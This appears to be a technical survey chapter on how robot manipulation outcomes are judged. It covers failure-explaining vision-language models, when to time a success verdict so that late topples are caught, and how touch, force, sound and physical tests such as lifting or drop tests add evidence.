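A judge can correctly report a failure but give the wrong reason for it. The mistaken reason makes no difference to a laboratory that only counts successes, but a robot that acts on it may correct the wrong thing.

*Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest numbers. The team recorded 5,202 attempts with a two-armed robot, most of them remotely controlled by a person, and had people mark what went wrong and when. Their benchmark, ViFailback, uses 500 of these attempts. The models had to judge whether the attempt succeeded, then choose the frame where failure was about to happen, the step where it began and the type of failure, and finally write an explanation of the cause. The team trained its own model, ViFailback-8B, on the rest of the data.

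| Model | Verdict | Moment | Step | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.1% | 47.6% | 33.5% | 40.7% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 47.0% | 13.9% | 40.9% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93.6% | 36.2% | 26.1% | 49.0% | 60.5% |
| ViFailback-8B | 98.2% | 92.6% | 93.5% | 90.8% | 84.0% |

The general models were usually right that an attempt had failed but often wrong about when and how. The benchmark has 445 failures and 55 successes, so Gemini 2.5 Pro must have recognised at least about 92% of the failures, even if it classified every success correctly. Of the failures it recognised, it identified the right moment for at most about 52% and the right type for at most about 44%. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, because the questions were multiple choice.

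The verdict scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that always answers "failure" would get 89%. All three general models are also old by now. ViFailback-8B got its high scores on the same robot and camera arrangement as in its training data. Its training recordings cover 95 of the 100 tasks, so at least 17 of the benchmark's 22 tasks must also be in the training data. In FailBench, ViFailback-8B was one of the two detectors that reported failure for almost everything, and any explanation of a failure, however detailed, would be wrong for an attempt that succeeded.

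*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) also trained a model to explain failures, using successful simulated demonstrations altered in seven ways. The gripper stays open, loosens its grip on the way, goes to the wrong place, turns by the wrong amount or doesn't turn, or the robot does things in the wrong order or handles the wrong object. Because software made each change, it could also write the explanation without a person, and this produced about 49,000 training examples. Like I-FailSense, the model receives all the images joined into one picture. It outputs whether the current step succeeded and, if not, why.

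In a second simulator, AHA got every verdict right, but its explanations were often incomplete or wrong, scoring only 0.633 for similarity to the reference explanations on a scale from 0 to 1. On real recordings, it got 64.3% of the verdicts right and its explanations scored 0.465, compared with 57.1% and 0.418 for GPT-4o with five worked examples in its prompt. Duan and colleagues note that AHA's explanations stay close to the kinds of failure in its training data, so it may describe a new kind of failure as one it was trained on.

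The explanation scores are not very reliable. Duan and colleagues had another language model compare each explanation with the reference. On their main simulated test, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, an older general model, got only 8% of the verdicts right but scored 0.648 for its explanations, not far below AHA's 0.768, which suggests that the comparison was too lenient. Zeng and colleagues also used a language model, GPT-4o, to score the reasons, while Liu and colleagues used people.

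Yes/no labels are plentiful, but written explanations are harder to collect. *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARMOR, a model designed to learn from many yes/no labels and a few written explanations. ARMOR produces a verdict and an explanation, uses both as input for the next round, and repeats this along several separate paths. It then returns the answer with the highest certainty. Qi and colleagues report improvements over earlier methods of up to 30% in detecting failures and up to 100% in how well explanations match the reference, as scored by a language model. Typical gains may be smaller. Choosing the most certain answer also won't help if the model assigns high certainty to a wrong one.

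Errors in timing also affect the advice a model gives. When Zeng and colleagues showed ViFailback-8B the decisive frame, it was right 93% of the time about which movement would avoid the failure. When it had to find that frame itself and write out its reasoning, its score fell to 48%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58% to 13%. The second test also asked for free-form answers instead of multiple choice, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

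A model's corrections can help a robot even when they are imperfect. Zeng and colleagues had ViFailback-8B monitor a robot during three new tasks and draw corrections on the camera image when it detected a failure. The robot completed 46 of 63 attempts with this help and 33 of 63 without it. Some of the 13 extra successes may have come from the second chance alone, so a fair test of the corrections would add a third condition in which the robot tries again without them whenever the model reports a failure.

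## Results that reverse after the robot reports success

A bottle may stand for half a second after a robot puts it down and then fall over. If it falls, a verdict based on the first upright frame will be wrong, even if the view was clear. The judge therefore has to keep watching after the robot lets go, and someone has to decide for how long.

### How a success comes undone

| What happens | Why it looks like a success at first | When it shows |
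|---|---|---|
| The object slips | The fingers were carrying part of its weight | Right after release, or slowly on a slope |
| It rolls away | It starts from rest on a slightly tilted table | Within a few seconds |
| It topples | Its centre of mass is only just past the edge of its support | Usually within a second |
| A finger drags it along | It touches or sticks to the open gripper | As the hand pulls back |
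| A folded cloth springs open | The fingers were pressing the fold flat | Within seconds |
| A latch hasn't caught | Friction holds the door shut | When something pushes or pulls the door |
| A later step undoes the result | Nothing is wrong yet | Any time before the task ends |

Waiting reveals the slips, rolls, topples and unfolding, because these objects were never stable without the gripper. It may not reveal a latch that failed to catch, since the door can stay shut for an hour and then open at the first tug.

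How a robot releases an object often determines whether the object stays in place. In *VREgo* (2026), a policy tried to release a cube 1.5–2.2 cm lower than the studs underneath allowed, so it pressed the cube onto them. The cube tilted and tipped off once the gripper let go. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (2026) describes a marker that toppled during or just after release. The developers addressed this by making the fingers pause for 0.15 seconds and open more slowly.

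Toppling is fast even when an object starts almost in balance. For a thin upright object of height *h*, the time to tip over is roughly

time = √(2*h* / 3*g*) × ln(2 × final lean / starting lean)

where *g* is 9.8 m/s² and both leans are angles past the balance point. A phone 15 cm tall that starts 1 degree past balance reaches 30 degrees in 0.41 seconds. Starting at 0.1 degrees, it takes 0.65 seconds, and at 0.01 degrees, 0.88. Rolling can take longer. On a table tilted by one degree, a cylinder moves about 6 cm in the first second and needs 2.3 seconds to cover 30 cm, ignoring friction that slows the roll.

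Low speed doesn't prove that an object has come to rest. *ManipScope* (2026) requires a placed object to move slower than 0.08 m/s and turn slower than 1 radian per second. The phone that starts 0.1 degrees past balance would stay below both limits for almost half a second while falling.

### Three rules for timing the verdict

A judge can report success at the first moment the conditions hold, only after they have held for a set period, or only if they hold at the end of the whole task. The rules can disagree about a single attempt. Suppose a robot has to stack three blocks and then put some tools away:

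| Time | What happens | First moment | Held for one second | End of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 s | The robot releases the third block, with all three in position | success | no verdict yet | no verdict yet |
| 10.4 s | The stack falls | success | no verdict yet | no verdict yet |
| 20.0 s | The robot finishes rebuilding the stack | success | no verdict yet | no verdict yet |
| 21.0 s | The stack is still standing | success | success | no verdict yet |
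| 28.0 s | The arm knocks it over while moving a tool | success | success | no verdict yet |
| 30.0 s | The task ends with the blocks on the table | success | success | failure |

The right rule depends on the instruction. The first rule is fine for ringing a bell, which takes only a moment. *SOLE-R1* (2026) uses it for all its tasks and explicitly counts brief successes, such as lifting an object for a moment. If the blocks are supposed to stay stacked, only the third rule gives the right answer here. Even that rule can fail, because a stack that starts to fall just before the recording ends may still look fine in the last frame. Requiring the conditions to hold throughout the last second reduces this risk.

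*ManiSkill-HAB* (2024) shows how much the choice can matter. It reports both success at any moment and success at the end for simulated robots picking up household objects. The table shows the results for one object, with 1,000 attempts per policy:

| Policy | Success at some moment | Success at the end | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, this object only | 82.3% | 72.5% | 12% |
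| Reinforcement learning, all objects | 79.0% | 60.8% | 23% |
| Imitation of recorded attempts | 72.6% | 70.6% | 3% |

The imitation policy comes last under the first rule and second under the other. (A lost success doesn't necessarily mean that the robot dropped the object.)

The second rule also helps when a robot overshoots. In *Vegetable Peeling* (2024), a robot hand turns a vegetable to a target angle and may swing back and forth around that angle. An attempt counts as a success only if the angle is right and all fingertips touch the vegetable for eight steps in a row.

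A required holding period can cause false failures if the deadline is tight. *Hetero-Associative Visuomotor Memory* (2026) tested a simulated robot that passes a cube from one gripper to the other. After the benchmark first reported success, a stricter rule required the receiving gripper to hold the cube alone for half a second within the next two seconds. For one version of the policy, 183 successes failed the stricter rule. Many of these handovers were complete but slow, since the gripper still held the cube ten seconds later in 120 of them.

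### Premature verdicts in simulators

Many simulated benchmarks end the attempt as soon as their success checker reports success. Song and colleagues found 61 defects in the checkers of three such benchmarks, and in three of those defects the checker gave its verdict too early. In one case, three blocks each overhung the one below by an amount the checker allowed, but the overhangs added up. The benchmark recorded a success at the first step, and the stack was falling within 60 milliseconds.

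In a stack of three blocks 5 cm wide, for example, each block could sit 2 cm to the right of the one below. Each adjacent pair would be stable alone, but the shared centre of mass of the upper two would be 3 cm from the middle of the bottom block, half a centimetre past its edge.

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers so that the conditions must hold for one second, which matches the toppling times above. Few of the defects were of this kind, but they accounted for 50 of the 205 verdicts that changed when the team rescored attempts by five policies on the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0. In those 50 attempts, the robot succeeded but the result didn't last. In one, a phone tipped over within a second of being placed on its stand.

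*Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a simulator counted a robot's attempt to store a block in a drawer as a success while the block was still falling at about 1.66 m/s.

Ending the attempt at the first success also leaves no record of what would have happened next. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested leading AI models on the LIBERO-10 robot tasks under this rule, so an object that would have rolled off the table a second later counts as a success. The recording stops too early to show the fall, but running the simulation for a few more seconds would show it. *Embodied Playground* (2026) sets how long success must last for each task. Books on a shelf must meet all the placement rules for half a second, and rings stacked on pegs must stay stable for one second. When a task involves hitting some objects and avoiding others, the check continues for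 at least three seconds after the last required hit.

### Choosing the waiting time

A longer wait catches more reversals but delays the robot. Let *q* be the chance that an apparent success will reverse, and τ the average time a reversal takes to show. Let *C* be the cost of missing one, in seconds of the robot's time. If reversals become steadily rarer with time, the share that hasn't shown after *w* seconds is about e^(−*w*/τ), and

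expected cost = *w* + *q* × *C* × e^(−*w*/τ)

The first term is the delay and the second is the cost of missed reversals. The total is lowest at

best wait = τ × ln(*q* × *C* / τ)

or at zero if *q* × *C* is less than τ. The table gives some made-up cases, all with a 5% chance of reversal:

| Case | τ | *C* | Best wait | Apparent successes that still reverse later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks topple, and restacking takes a minute | 0.3 s | 60 s | 0.7 s | 0.5% |
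| Blocks topple and stop work for an hour | 0.3 s | 3,600 s | 1.9 s | 0.01% |
| A bottle rolls off, and fetching it takes a minute | 2 s | 60 s | 0.8 s | 3.3% |
| A bottle rolls off and stops work for an hour | 2 s | 3,600 s | 9.0 s | 0.06% |
| A pipe leaks, and cleaning up takes an hour | 2 hours | 3,600 s | 0 s | 5% |

A laboratory can estimate *q* and τ by recording for 30 seconds after each of 100 apparent successes and noting which reverse and when. If none reverse, the true rate could still be about 3%. For the cube handover, checking at 10 seconds instead of 5 changed the result in only 0.5% of attempts.

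The clock should start only when the hand is clear and the object has stopped moving, because even a good placement may wobble at first. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) defines a test that could identify this moment in simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks. An object counts as settled if it has suitable support, hardly moves relative to that support and is more than 1 cm from the gripper. It must settle within five seconds of release, but it doesn't have to stay settled for any set period.

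Huang and colleagues also explain their choice of a 0.25-second window for filtering out flickering measurements. Noise lasted one or two frames and real stable periods lasted at least seven, so they set the window at five frames. They found no such gap for settling times. Some objects took longer than five seconds, and 22% of those slow cases never settled before the recording ended. The team kept the five-second limit because a longer one would only have delayed the same verdict in those cases. But an object still moving when the recording stops might settle later, so its outcome is unknown.

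Waiting is cheap if a fixed camera can take another picture while the robot works on something else.

### Failures too slow for any fixed wait

In the leak example, the formula gives a wait of zero because a few seconds of watching would catch almost nothing. A joint that drips once every ten seconds has only a 10% chance of dripping during a one-second check. At 0.05 ml per drop, it loses 18 ml an hour and more than 400 ml a day.

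Creep, the slow movement of a material under load, is just as hard to see. If an adhesive hook slides down a wall by 1 mm per hour, a camera that covers 0.9 mm per pixel will take almost an hour to record a shift of one pixel. A glued joint may look perfect until someone puts weight on it. The verdict on such tasks needs to stay provisional until a scheduled second check, perhaps the next day, or a test that loads the joint once the glue has set.

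### Late failures on real robots

Late failures occur on real robots, but the evidence rarely shows how often. A robot can lift an object and then drop it while carrying it. *VG-Steer* (2026) tested a method for guiding a real robot's hand to the right object. In one experiment, all 31 failures without guidance were missed grasps. Guidance reduced these to 13, and the remaining failures shifted towards drops during transport. A judge that reported success as soon as the fingers closed on the object would miss those drops.

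In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023) had three-fingered robots lift and turn a cube. Vibration could make the cube slip and fall, so the team also trained a policy with smoother movements. They suspect the vibration came from flexing hardware and soft fingertips, which their simulation didn't model. A grasp that holds in a simulator may therefore slip on a real robot.

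Some studies of placement include a waiting period in their definition of success. *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026) requires a Rubik's cube placed on a block to stay there throughout an observation period after release. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) requires a mug to remain upright after release in one task and, in another, to be inside a marked square once all motion has stopped. These rules prevent false successes, but they count a late fall as an ordinary failure, so the success rate doesn't show how many placements looked right at first.

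Predicting stability only partly replaces waiting to see whether an object stays in place. *A Robust Placeability Metric for Model-Free Unified Pick-and-Place Reasoning* (2025) estimates whether an object will stand where a robot puts it, and tests the method on real shelves. The estimate leaves out friction, so it may overestimate the stability of objects that slide instead of toppling.

### Checking earlier steps again

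In a long task, the robot's own later actions are a common cause of an earlier success being undone. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* describes a robot that opened a drawer and then pushed it shut during a later grasp. None of its policies for opening drawers could handle the arm's new position.

*LADDER* (2026) tested robot control systems on simulated tasks that require moving up to ten objects. It judged success at the end of each task and recorded which completed steps were later undone. CaP-X, which writes programs to control the robot, lost 15–25% of its completed steps this way, depending on the test suite. GPT-Policy, which uses GPT-6 Astra to choose one action at a time, lost 2–6%. In one suite, most losses occurred because objects slid or rolled away, while in the other two, collisions were the most common cause. Some of the lost steps may never have been stable, since a step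 counts as completed even if its conditions held only for a moment.

Some progress measures hide such losses. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) keeps a step marked as complete even if the robot later undoes it. This is useful for measuring how far a policy got, but not for deciding what the robot should do next. *Grana* (2026) describes a recording in which a robot lost a screw, picked up a drill and brought it to the empty hole before going back for the screw. The robot made no progress for 19 seconds. Checking for the screw before reaching for the drill could have saved much of that time.

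But models are still poor at checking many steps at once. In *LADDER*, Gemini 3.7 Flash assessed every step correctly in 70.8% of the images, the best result of the ten models tested, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 53.2%. When asked about one step at a time, Gemini 3.7 Flash recognised 96.6% of unfinished steps but only 59.4% of finished ones. If a model judges a finished step to be unfinished, the robot can undo the step when it repeats the command and picks up an object that was already in place. *LADDER* attributes the loss of at most 1% of any system's steps to such repeated commands.

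More checks also mean more false alarms. In a ten-step task, checking all completed steps after each step takes 55 checks. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 94%. Checking each step once when the robot completes it and all ten again at the end takes 20 checks and lowers that chance to 64%. That is still high, so after an alarm the robot should take a second look before it moves anything.

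## Touch, force and sound as evidence

A screw cap can look the same whether it is tight or loose. *Multimodal Behaviour Trees for Robotic Laboratory Task Automation* (Fakhruldeen, Nambiar and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that screwed caps onto glass vials. Its final check used a force sensor in its wrist and touch pads on its fingers, but not the camera, because even people couldn't tell from the images whether a vial was sealed. Such sensors can distinguish attempts that look identical on camera, so they can reduce errors that would remain even with a better view.

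### Touch pads on the fingers

A camera-based touch pad is a small block of soft gel with a reflective coating on the outside. Coloured lights shine on the coating from different directions, and a camera behind the gel films it. An object pressed into the gel leaves its shape in the coating, which changes the colours in the image. The GelSight pads in *More Than a Feeling* (2018) cover 24 × 18 mm with 1280 × 960 pixels, or about 0.02 mm per pixel. This is nearly 50 times finer than an external camera that covers 0.9 mm per pixel.

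To judge a grasp, software compares each pad's image with one taken before contact. A dent in both pads means both fingers are touching something. The object is probably slipping if the dent shrinks, the gel stretches, or the object's texture moves across the pad. When an empty gripper closes completely, its pads can also dent each other.

*The Feeling of Success* (Calandra, Owens and colleagues, 2017) tested whether touch helps predict if a grasp will hold. A robot made 9,269 grasps of 106 objects, with varying grip force, height and angle. Each time, it closed its fingers, lifted, and waited two seconds. A network received images from before the grasp and from the moment the fingers had closed, and predicted whether the object would still be in the gripper after the wait. None of the test objects appeared in its training data.

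| Sensors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chance level | 61.8% |
| Colour camera | 68.8% |
| Depth camera | 73.2% |
| Touch pads | 75.6% |
| Touch pads and colour camera | 77.8% |

The colour camera and touch pads together scored nine points higher than the camera alone, but only two points higher than the pads alone. The depth camera came within three points of the touch pads, so touch's advantage over the colour camera may be partly because a single colour image shows shape poorly.

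The team then had the robot try random grasps on 12 new objects and lift only when the network gave at least a 90% chance of success. Of 120 lifts, 80% succeeded with the camera alone and 94% with the camera and touch. With the camera alone, the robot sometimes lifted when one finger wasn't touching the object, which never happened with touch. The procedure could be slow, though, and one object took 45 tries.

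These predictions were made before the lift. Touch should do better afterwards, when the pads show whether the object is still there. Calandra and colleagues used this to label their data. A second network classified the outcome from touch images taken after the two-second wait, and people checked the doubtful cases. This may have favoured touch slightly, because an odd-looking gel could cause both networks to make the same mistake. Gels also wear out and tear, and a replacement looks a little different, so a model trained on one gel may do worse on the next.

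Newer experiments with robot policies suggest where touch helps most. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), adding touch sensing to robots without a wrist camera raised their success rate by 60 percentage points when taking an object out of an opaque bag and by 32 points when inserting a plug. It made no difference when placing a rigid block. Touch would probably help a judge most on the kinds of tasks where it helped the robots, but the experiment didn't test a judge.

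### Force at the wrist

A force sensor between the arm and the gripper measures pushes and twists in three directions, often hundreds of times per second. After a successful lift, it should register the object's weight, which for a 60 g carrot is about 0.6 newtons (N).

Other forces can hide a signal that small. If the gripper weighs 800 g and tilts by 5 degrees after the robot has zeroed the sensor, the sideways reading changes by 0.7 N. If the arm accelerates upwards at 1 m/s², the gripper adds 0.8 N. The robot therefore has to hold still and subtract the gripper's weight. To calibrate their sensor for this in *REASSEMBLE*, Sliwowski, Jadav and colleagues (2025) measured the empty gripper in six orientations.

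REASSEMBLE is the assembly dataset on which FailBench's judges did worst, and its force readings show events that are hard to see. Sliwowski and colleagues averaged the readings over many repetitions of each action. When the robot put down a peg, the force fell almost to zero as the gripper opened. When it inserted a waterproof connector, the force rose on contact and dipped briefly as the plug lined up with its socket. The gripper then pushed down until the connector snapped in. Such patterns are harder to find in the single noisy recording a judge has to work from than in an average.

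A force peak alone doesn't prove that a part is in place. The survey *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) notes that a robot feels strong resistance when a peg reaches the end of its hole or a door reaches its limit. But *CoTacWAM* (2026) points out that a plug pressed against the panel around its socket can meet similar resistance. The CoTacWAM detector therefore uses the recent history of force and motion, and it reports a failure only if its score is high for a sustained period.

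The arm's position can help tell a fully inserted peg from a jammed one. Suppose a hole is 20 mm deep and a peg jams at 18 mm. The force peak may look normal, but the arm has stopped 2 mm too high. This check fails if the peg slides 2 mm up between the fingers during the push, because the arm then travels the full 20 mm while the peg stops at 18 mm. A touch pad could reveal that slide.

### Motor load and joint readings

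A robot without a force sensor can estimate forces from how hard its motors are working, but the arm's own weight accounts for most of the reading. If an arm weighs 5 kg and its centre of mass is 30 cm from the shoulder, the shoulder motor must supply about 15 newton-metres to hold it up. A 60 g carrot held 60 cm from the shoulder adds 0.35 newton-metres, or about 2%, and joint friction could hide that.

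Larger disturbances are easier to detect. In *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), adding joint-torque readings to a video-based detector removed some of its false alarms. The readings also made it clearer when a robot arm was straining against its joint limits.

Bedi's study of false successes shows how a simulator can make joint readings look more useful than they are. The two tasks were passing a cube between two arms and inserting a peg. Bedi caused failures in both by shifting and turning the objects slightly and by varying their friction.

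The joint-speed detector used 39 statistics, while the camera detector used only the object's horizontal position, vertical position and area in the final image. Bedi tested each detector on 150 attempts per task.

| Task | Detector | False successes caught | True successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | Joint speeds | 97% | 97% |
| Passing a cube | Camera | 99% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | Joint speeds | 65% | 81% |
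| Inserting a peg | Camera | 94% | 99% |

Bedi treats the joint-speed results as upper bounds, mainly because the simulator had no sensor noise. Early in the cube task, the average joint-speed measurement was 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. This small difference is about as large as the spread within each group, because the simulated arm moved almost identically every time. If both distributions were bell-shaped, this measurement alone would correctly rank a random pair of one true and one false success about 76% of the time. Sensor noise that spread the values by 0.01 would reduce that to about 53%.

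The program controlling the arms also inflated the peg result. It had access to the peg's true position and steered the arms towards it, so the joint speeds partly reflected how far Bedi had moved the peg. A learned policy might not adjust in the same way. Bedi regards the cube failures, which changed the load on the arm, as ordinary physical failures that a loose check had mislabelled.

The camera results may also be optimistic, since the images were clean renderings in which software could pick out the object by its colour. Bedi added force readings to the joint data too, but left those results out of the comparison because the readings made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence against force sensing in general, as it comes from two simulated tasks with one scripted controller.

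### Sound

A microphone can record a click that falls between two video frames. When a connector snaps into its socket, the click should coincide with a drop in force. A click alone is less convincing, because the gripper or another part can make a similar sound.

Sound can also show how full a container is. The air above the liquid resonates, and as the air column gets shorter, the pitch rises. For a straight glass, the pitch is roughly

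pitch = speed of sound / (4 × height of the air column)

An empty glass 20 cm tall resonates at about 430 Hz. The pitch rises to about 860 Hz when the glass is half full and about 1,700 Hz when 5 cm of air is left. If water keeps flowing but the pitch stops rising, the water may be missing the glass or overflowing. To estimate the amount of water from the pitch, the judge also needs the glass's dimensions, and a bottle with a narrow neck requires a different formula.

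REFLECT, Liu and colleagues' system that explains failures from written summaries, uses sound to find events. It first discards the parts of the recording below a set volume. A model trained on both audio and text then matches each remaining clip to an event description, which goes into the summary. This works for a dropped pot but may miss quieter events, such as a cloth sliding out of the fingers.

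*MicCheck* (2025) tested a cheap clip-on microphone attached to a gripper. A policy for picking up an object and pouring succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts with vision alone and 8 of 10 with sound added. In a sorting task that depended on hearing whether a container held an object, the robot succeeded 70% of the time when it did and 60% when it didn't. The robot succeeded every time at unplugging a connector, which makes a distinct and repeatable sound. These figures include handling mistakes, so they don't measure how accurately the robot interpreted the sounds.

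Some instructions can't be judged without sound. In *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026), an attempt counts as a success only if the robot completes the task after the relevant sound. A robot that presses the button on an alarm clock before the alarm rings has failed, but a silent video of that attempt may look the same as one of a successful attempt.

### Combining the sensors

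The vial-capping study is one of the few that directly compare success detection from different sensors on real hardware. Fakhruldeen and colleagues trained a separate model for each sensor and combined the models' outputs in a weighted vote. They tested each model on 50 new attempts, half of them deliberate failures, and then tested the combination on another 50. They did the same for a robot that places a rack of vials into a holder.

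| What the robot checks | Camera | Wrist force | Touch pads | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cap sits properly on the vial | 88% | 96% | 82% | 94% |
| The cap is tight | not used | 94% | 76% | 100% |
| The rack is in its holder | 90% | 94% | not used | 91% |

The paper reports that combining sensors by vote improved the capping results by 12%, but the baseline is the average of the individual sensors. Wrist force alone was better than the vote in two of the three rows. For tightness, the force model was right in 49 of the 50 combined tests, so adding touch corrected one verdict. The evidence for using force is therefore much stronger than the evidence for voting.

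Most of the models did worse on the robot than on stored test data. The touch model for tightness fell from 98% to 76%, mainly because it passed unsealed vials. Fakhruldeen and colleagues attribute this to crossed threads and dirt, among other causes. A crossed thread can make a cap hard to turn, like a tight one, before it has sealed the vial.

When the robot did the whole capping task on 25 vials, it declared 24 of them sealed, but two of those weren't. This is worse than expected from the tightness check's perfect score. One likely reason is that the robot repeats the check after every quarter turn, so it has several chances to stop too early on each vial.

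### Failures that produce normal readings

A sensor can also miss a failure when the contact is normal. In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reproduce the force, position and speed readings from normal runs of three industrial tasks. If a network reproduces new readings poorly, something is probably wrong. The scores below measure how well this method separated abnormal parts of a recording from normal ones.

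| Task | Failure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a cable | No plug in the gripper | 0.99 |
| Plugging in a cable | Plug misaligned | 0.98 |
| Plugging in a cable | Socket in the wrong place | 0.78 |
| Driving a screw | Hole blocked | 0.96 |
| Driving a screw | Hole has no thread | 0.84 |
| Driving a screw | No screw | 0.52 |
| Polishing a part | Part displaced by up to 3 cm | 0.37 |

The method detected a missing plug almost perfectly, but detected a missing screw barely better than chance. Without a plug, the force varied by only 0.2 N during a run, compared with 7 N normally. Without a screw, it still varied by 27 N, compared with 37 N normally, perhaps because the screwdriver pressed on the housing anyway. The plug detector also received data on how far the gripper was open, and the screw detector did not. In polishing, the force normally varies so much that this variation hid the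 effect of the displaced part.

Setting an alarm threshold was difficult even for failures detected with high AUROC. Grambow and colleagues found that small changes in the robot's starting position could cause false alarms.

Force and touch are also poor at showing which object the robot is handling and where that object ends up. A blue mug weighs the same as an otherwise identical red one and leaves the same dents in the touch pads. In *FELT* (2026), one of the failures was a test tube released outside its rack. The touch signal disappears when the gripper releases the tube, wherever the tube lands. Bedi notes that a cube placed 2 cm off target may also leave almost no trace in the arm's movements. The joint readings do show where the gripper opened, but the judge also needs to know where the target is, and that usually takes a camera.

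*FELT* predicts its touch images from camera images. These predictions may help a policy recognise contact, but they can't lower the error floor, because they add no evidence beyond what the camera images already contain.

### Giving the readings to a vision-language model

A VLM can't read a force sensor directly, so software has to convert the readings into text or a picture. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) turns arm and gripper movements into short descriptions and uses changes in those movements to pick the video frames that the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives. The table shows the results of removing either source of evidence.

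| Evidence | Correct verdict | Correct type of failure | Start of failure within 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and readings | 99.3% | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Images only | 98.2% | 57.4% | 30.8% |
| Readings only | 90.3% | 15.0% | 23.7% |

The readings helped the model much more in finding when an attempt went wrong than in judging whether it did. In one recording, the gripper opened too early, at 13.7 seconds, but the spill was not visible until 16.4 seconds. The high verdict scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because about 89% of the attempts failed.

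A second set of 100 longer attempts has a more even mix. On this set, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67% of verdicts right from images, 68% when it also received the raw readings as numbers, and 87% with the full system. The full system also changes which frames the model sees, so the descriptions may not account for all of the improvement. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 scored 88% from images alone and 83% when it also received the raw numbers.

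Those readings covered movement and gripper opening but not force. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) tested force readings on simulated grasps that had failed because of a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A small classifier identified the cause from force and gripper data 99% of the time, while no image-based classifier exceeded 55%. The gap was partly due to the simulator, whose images don't show grip force, weight or friction.

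Pathak and Krishna then gave six small open VLMs a ten-line summary of the same data. Four of them beat the 40% baseline of always naming the most common cause, but scored only 46–54%. The models were told in advance that each attempt had failed, so the test measures diagnosis, not success detection. Still, it shows that a model can have nearly enough evidence and make little use of it.

Policies can also fail to use the force readings they receive. *Demystifying When and Why VLAs Fail in Contact-Rich Tasks* (2026) replaced these readings with random noise to test whether policies designed to use force did so. ForceVLA got significantly worse only at inserting a key, and another policy, TA-VLA, showed no significant drop on any task. The same test would show whether force readings affect a judge's verdicts.

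No one has yet measured how much contact evidence would help on FailBench. Navasardyan and colleagues note that four of its datasets include force or sound recordings, but the judges received only images and the instruction. One of the four, REASSEMBLE, includes recordings from a wrist force sensor and three microphones. The person steering its robot could also feel scaled-down contact forces through the control device, which helped them tell, for example, whether a peg had lined up with its hole. *M2R2* (2025) uses the dataset's force and sound recordings, but only to divide the recordings into separate actions. A direct test would have the same model judge FailBench's 124 assembly clips from images alone, from images with the real force and sound data, and from images with noise in place of that data.

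## Physical tests: lifting, shaking, tugging and dropping

A physical test is an action chosen to make success and failure look or feel different. For example, a latched door and one that is shut but unlatched can look the same from every angle, no matter how long a robot watches. Pulling on the door shows the difference, because only the unlatched one opens.

A physical test can lower the error floor, which is the lowest error rate any judge could reach with the available evidence. Suppose a robot shuts 100 doors and 60 of them latch. If all 100 look alike, a judge does best by calling every one a success, and is wrong about 40. The robot then pulls on every door. Of the 40 unlatched doors, 37 open and three stick in their frames. The judge now has to be wrong only about those three, so the floor falls from 40% to 3%. But a pull, unlike another photograph, can change the result, for example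 by breaking a weak latch.

*Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016) surveys the general theory. One of its examples is a robot that has to work out whether two Lego blocks on a table are separate objects. Lifting the top block helps, but looking from more viewpoints doesn't. The paper also cites an experiment in which people had to find a matching object among irregular shapes. People were right 49% of the time with a single image, 72% when they watched the objects rotate, and 99% when they could handle them.

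Bohg and colleagues add that a robot learns more from a push if it knows how hard it pushed. If a stranger pushes a ball, the robot can infer little about the ball's weight from how far it rolls, because the force is unknown. A judge has the same problem when a robot pulls on a door and it stays shut. The door may be latched, or the robot may have hardly pulled, so the judge needs a record of the force as well as the images.

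### Lifting and dropping

Lifting is the simplest test of a grasp, because the grip has to carry the object's weight. A drop test then shows whether the gripper was holding anything:

1. The robot closes its gripper and lifts.
2. The arm moves out of the camera's view.
3. The camera photographs the bin.
4. The robot opens its gripper over the bin, and anything it was holding falls in.
5. The arm moves out of view again, and the camera takes a second photograph.
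6. Software subtracts one photograph from the other. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the grasp counts as a success.

Both photographs come after the grasp, so it doesn't matter if the robot pushed other objects around while grasping. The software also doesn't need to recognise the object.

Tests like these let researchers label grasps on a large scale without human labelers. *Supersizing Self-supervision* (Pinto and Gupta, 2015) used a lift and a force reading. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) added the drop test to a check of the finger opening, and *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used the drop test for reinforcement learning.

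| Project | Grasp attempts | Robots | How a grasp counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and Gupta | 50,567 in 700 hours | One type of two-armed robot | Force reading after raising the object 20 cm |
| Levine and colleagues | About 800,000 in two months | 6 to 14 arms | Finger opening, with a drop test for thin objects |
| Kalashnikov and colleagues | 580,000 in about 800 robot hours | 7 arms | Drop test |

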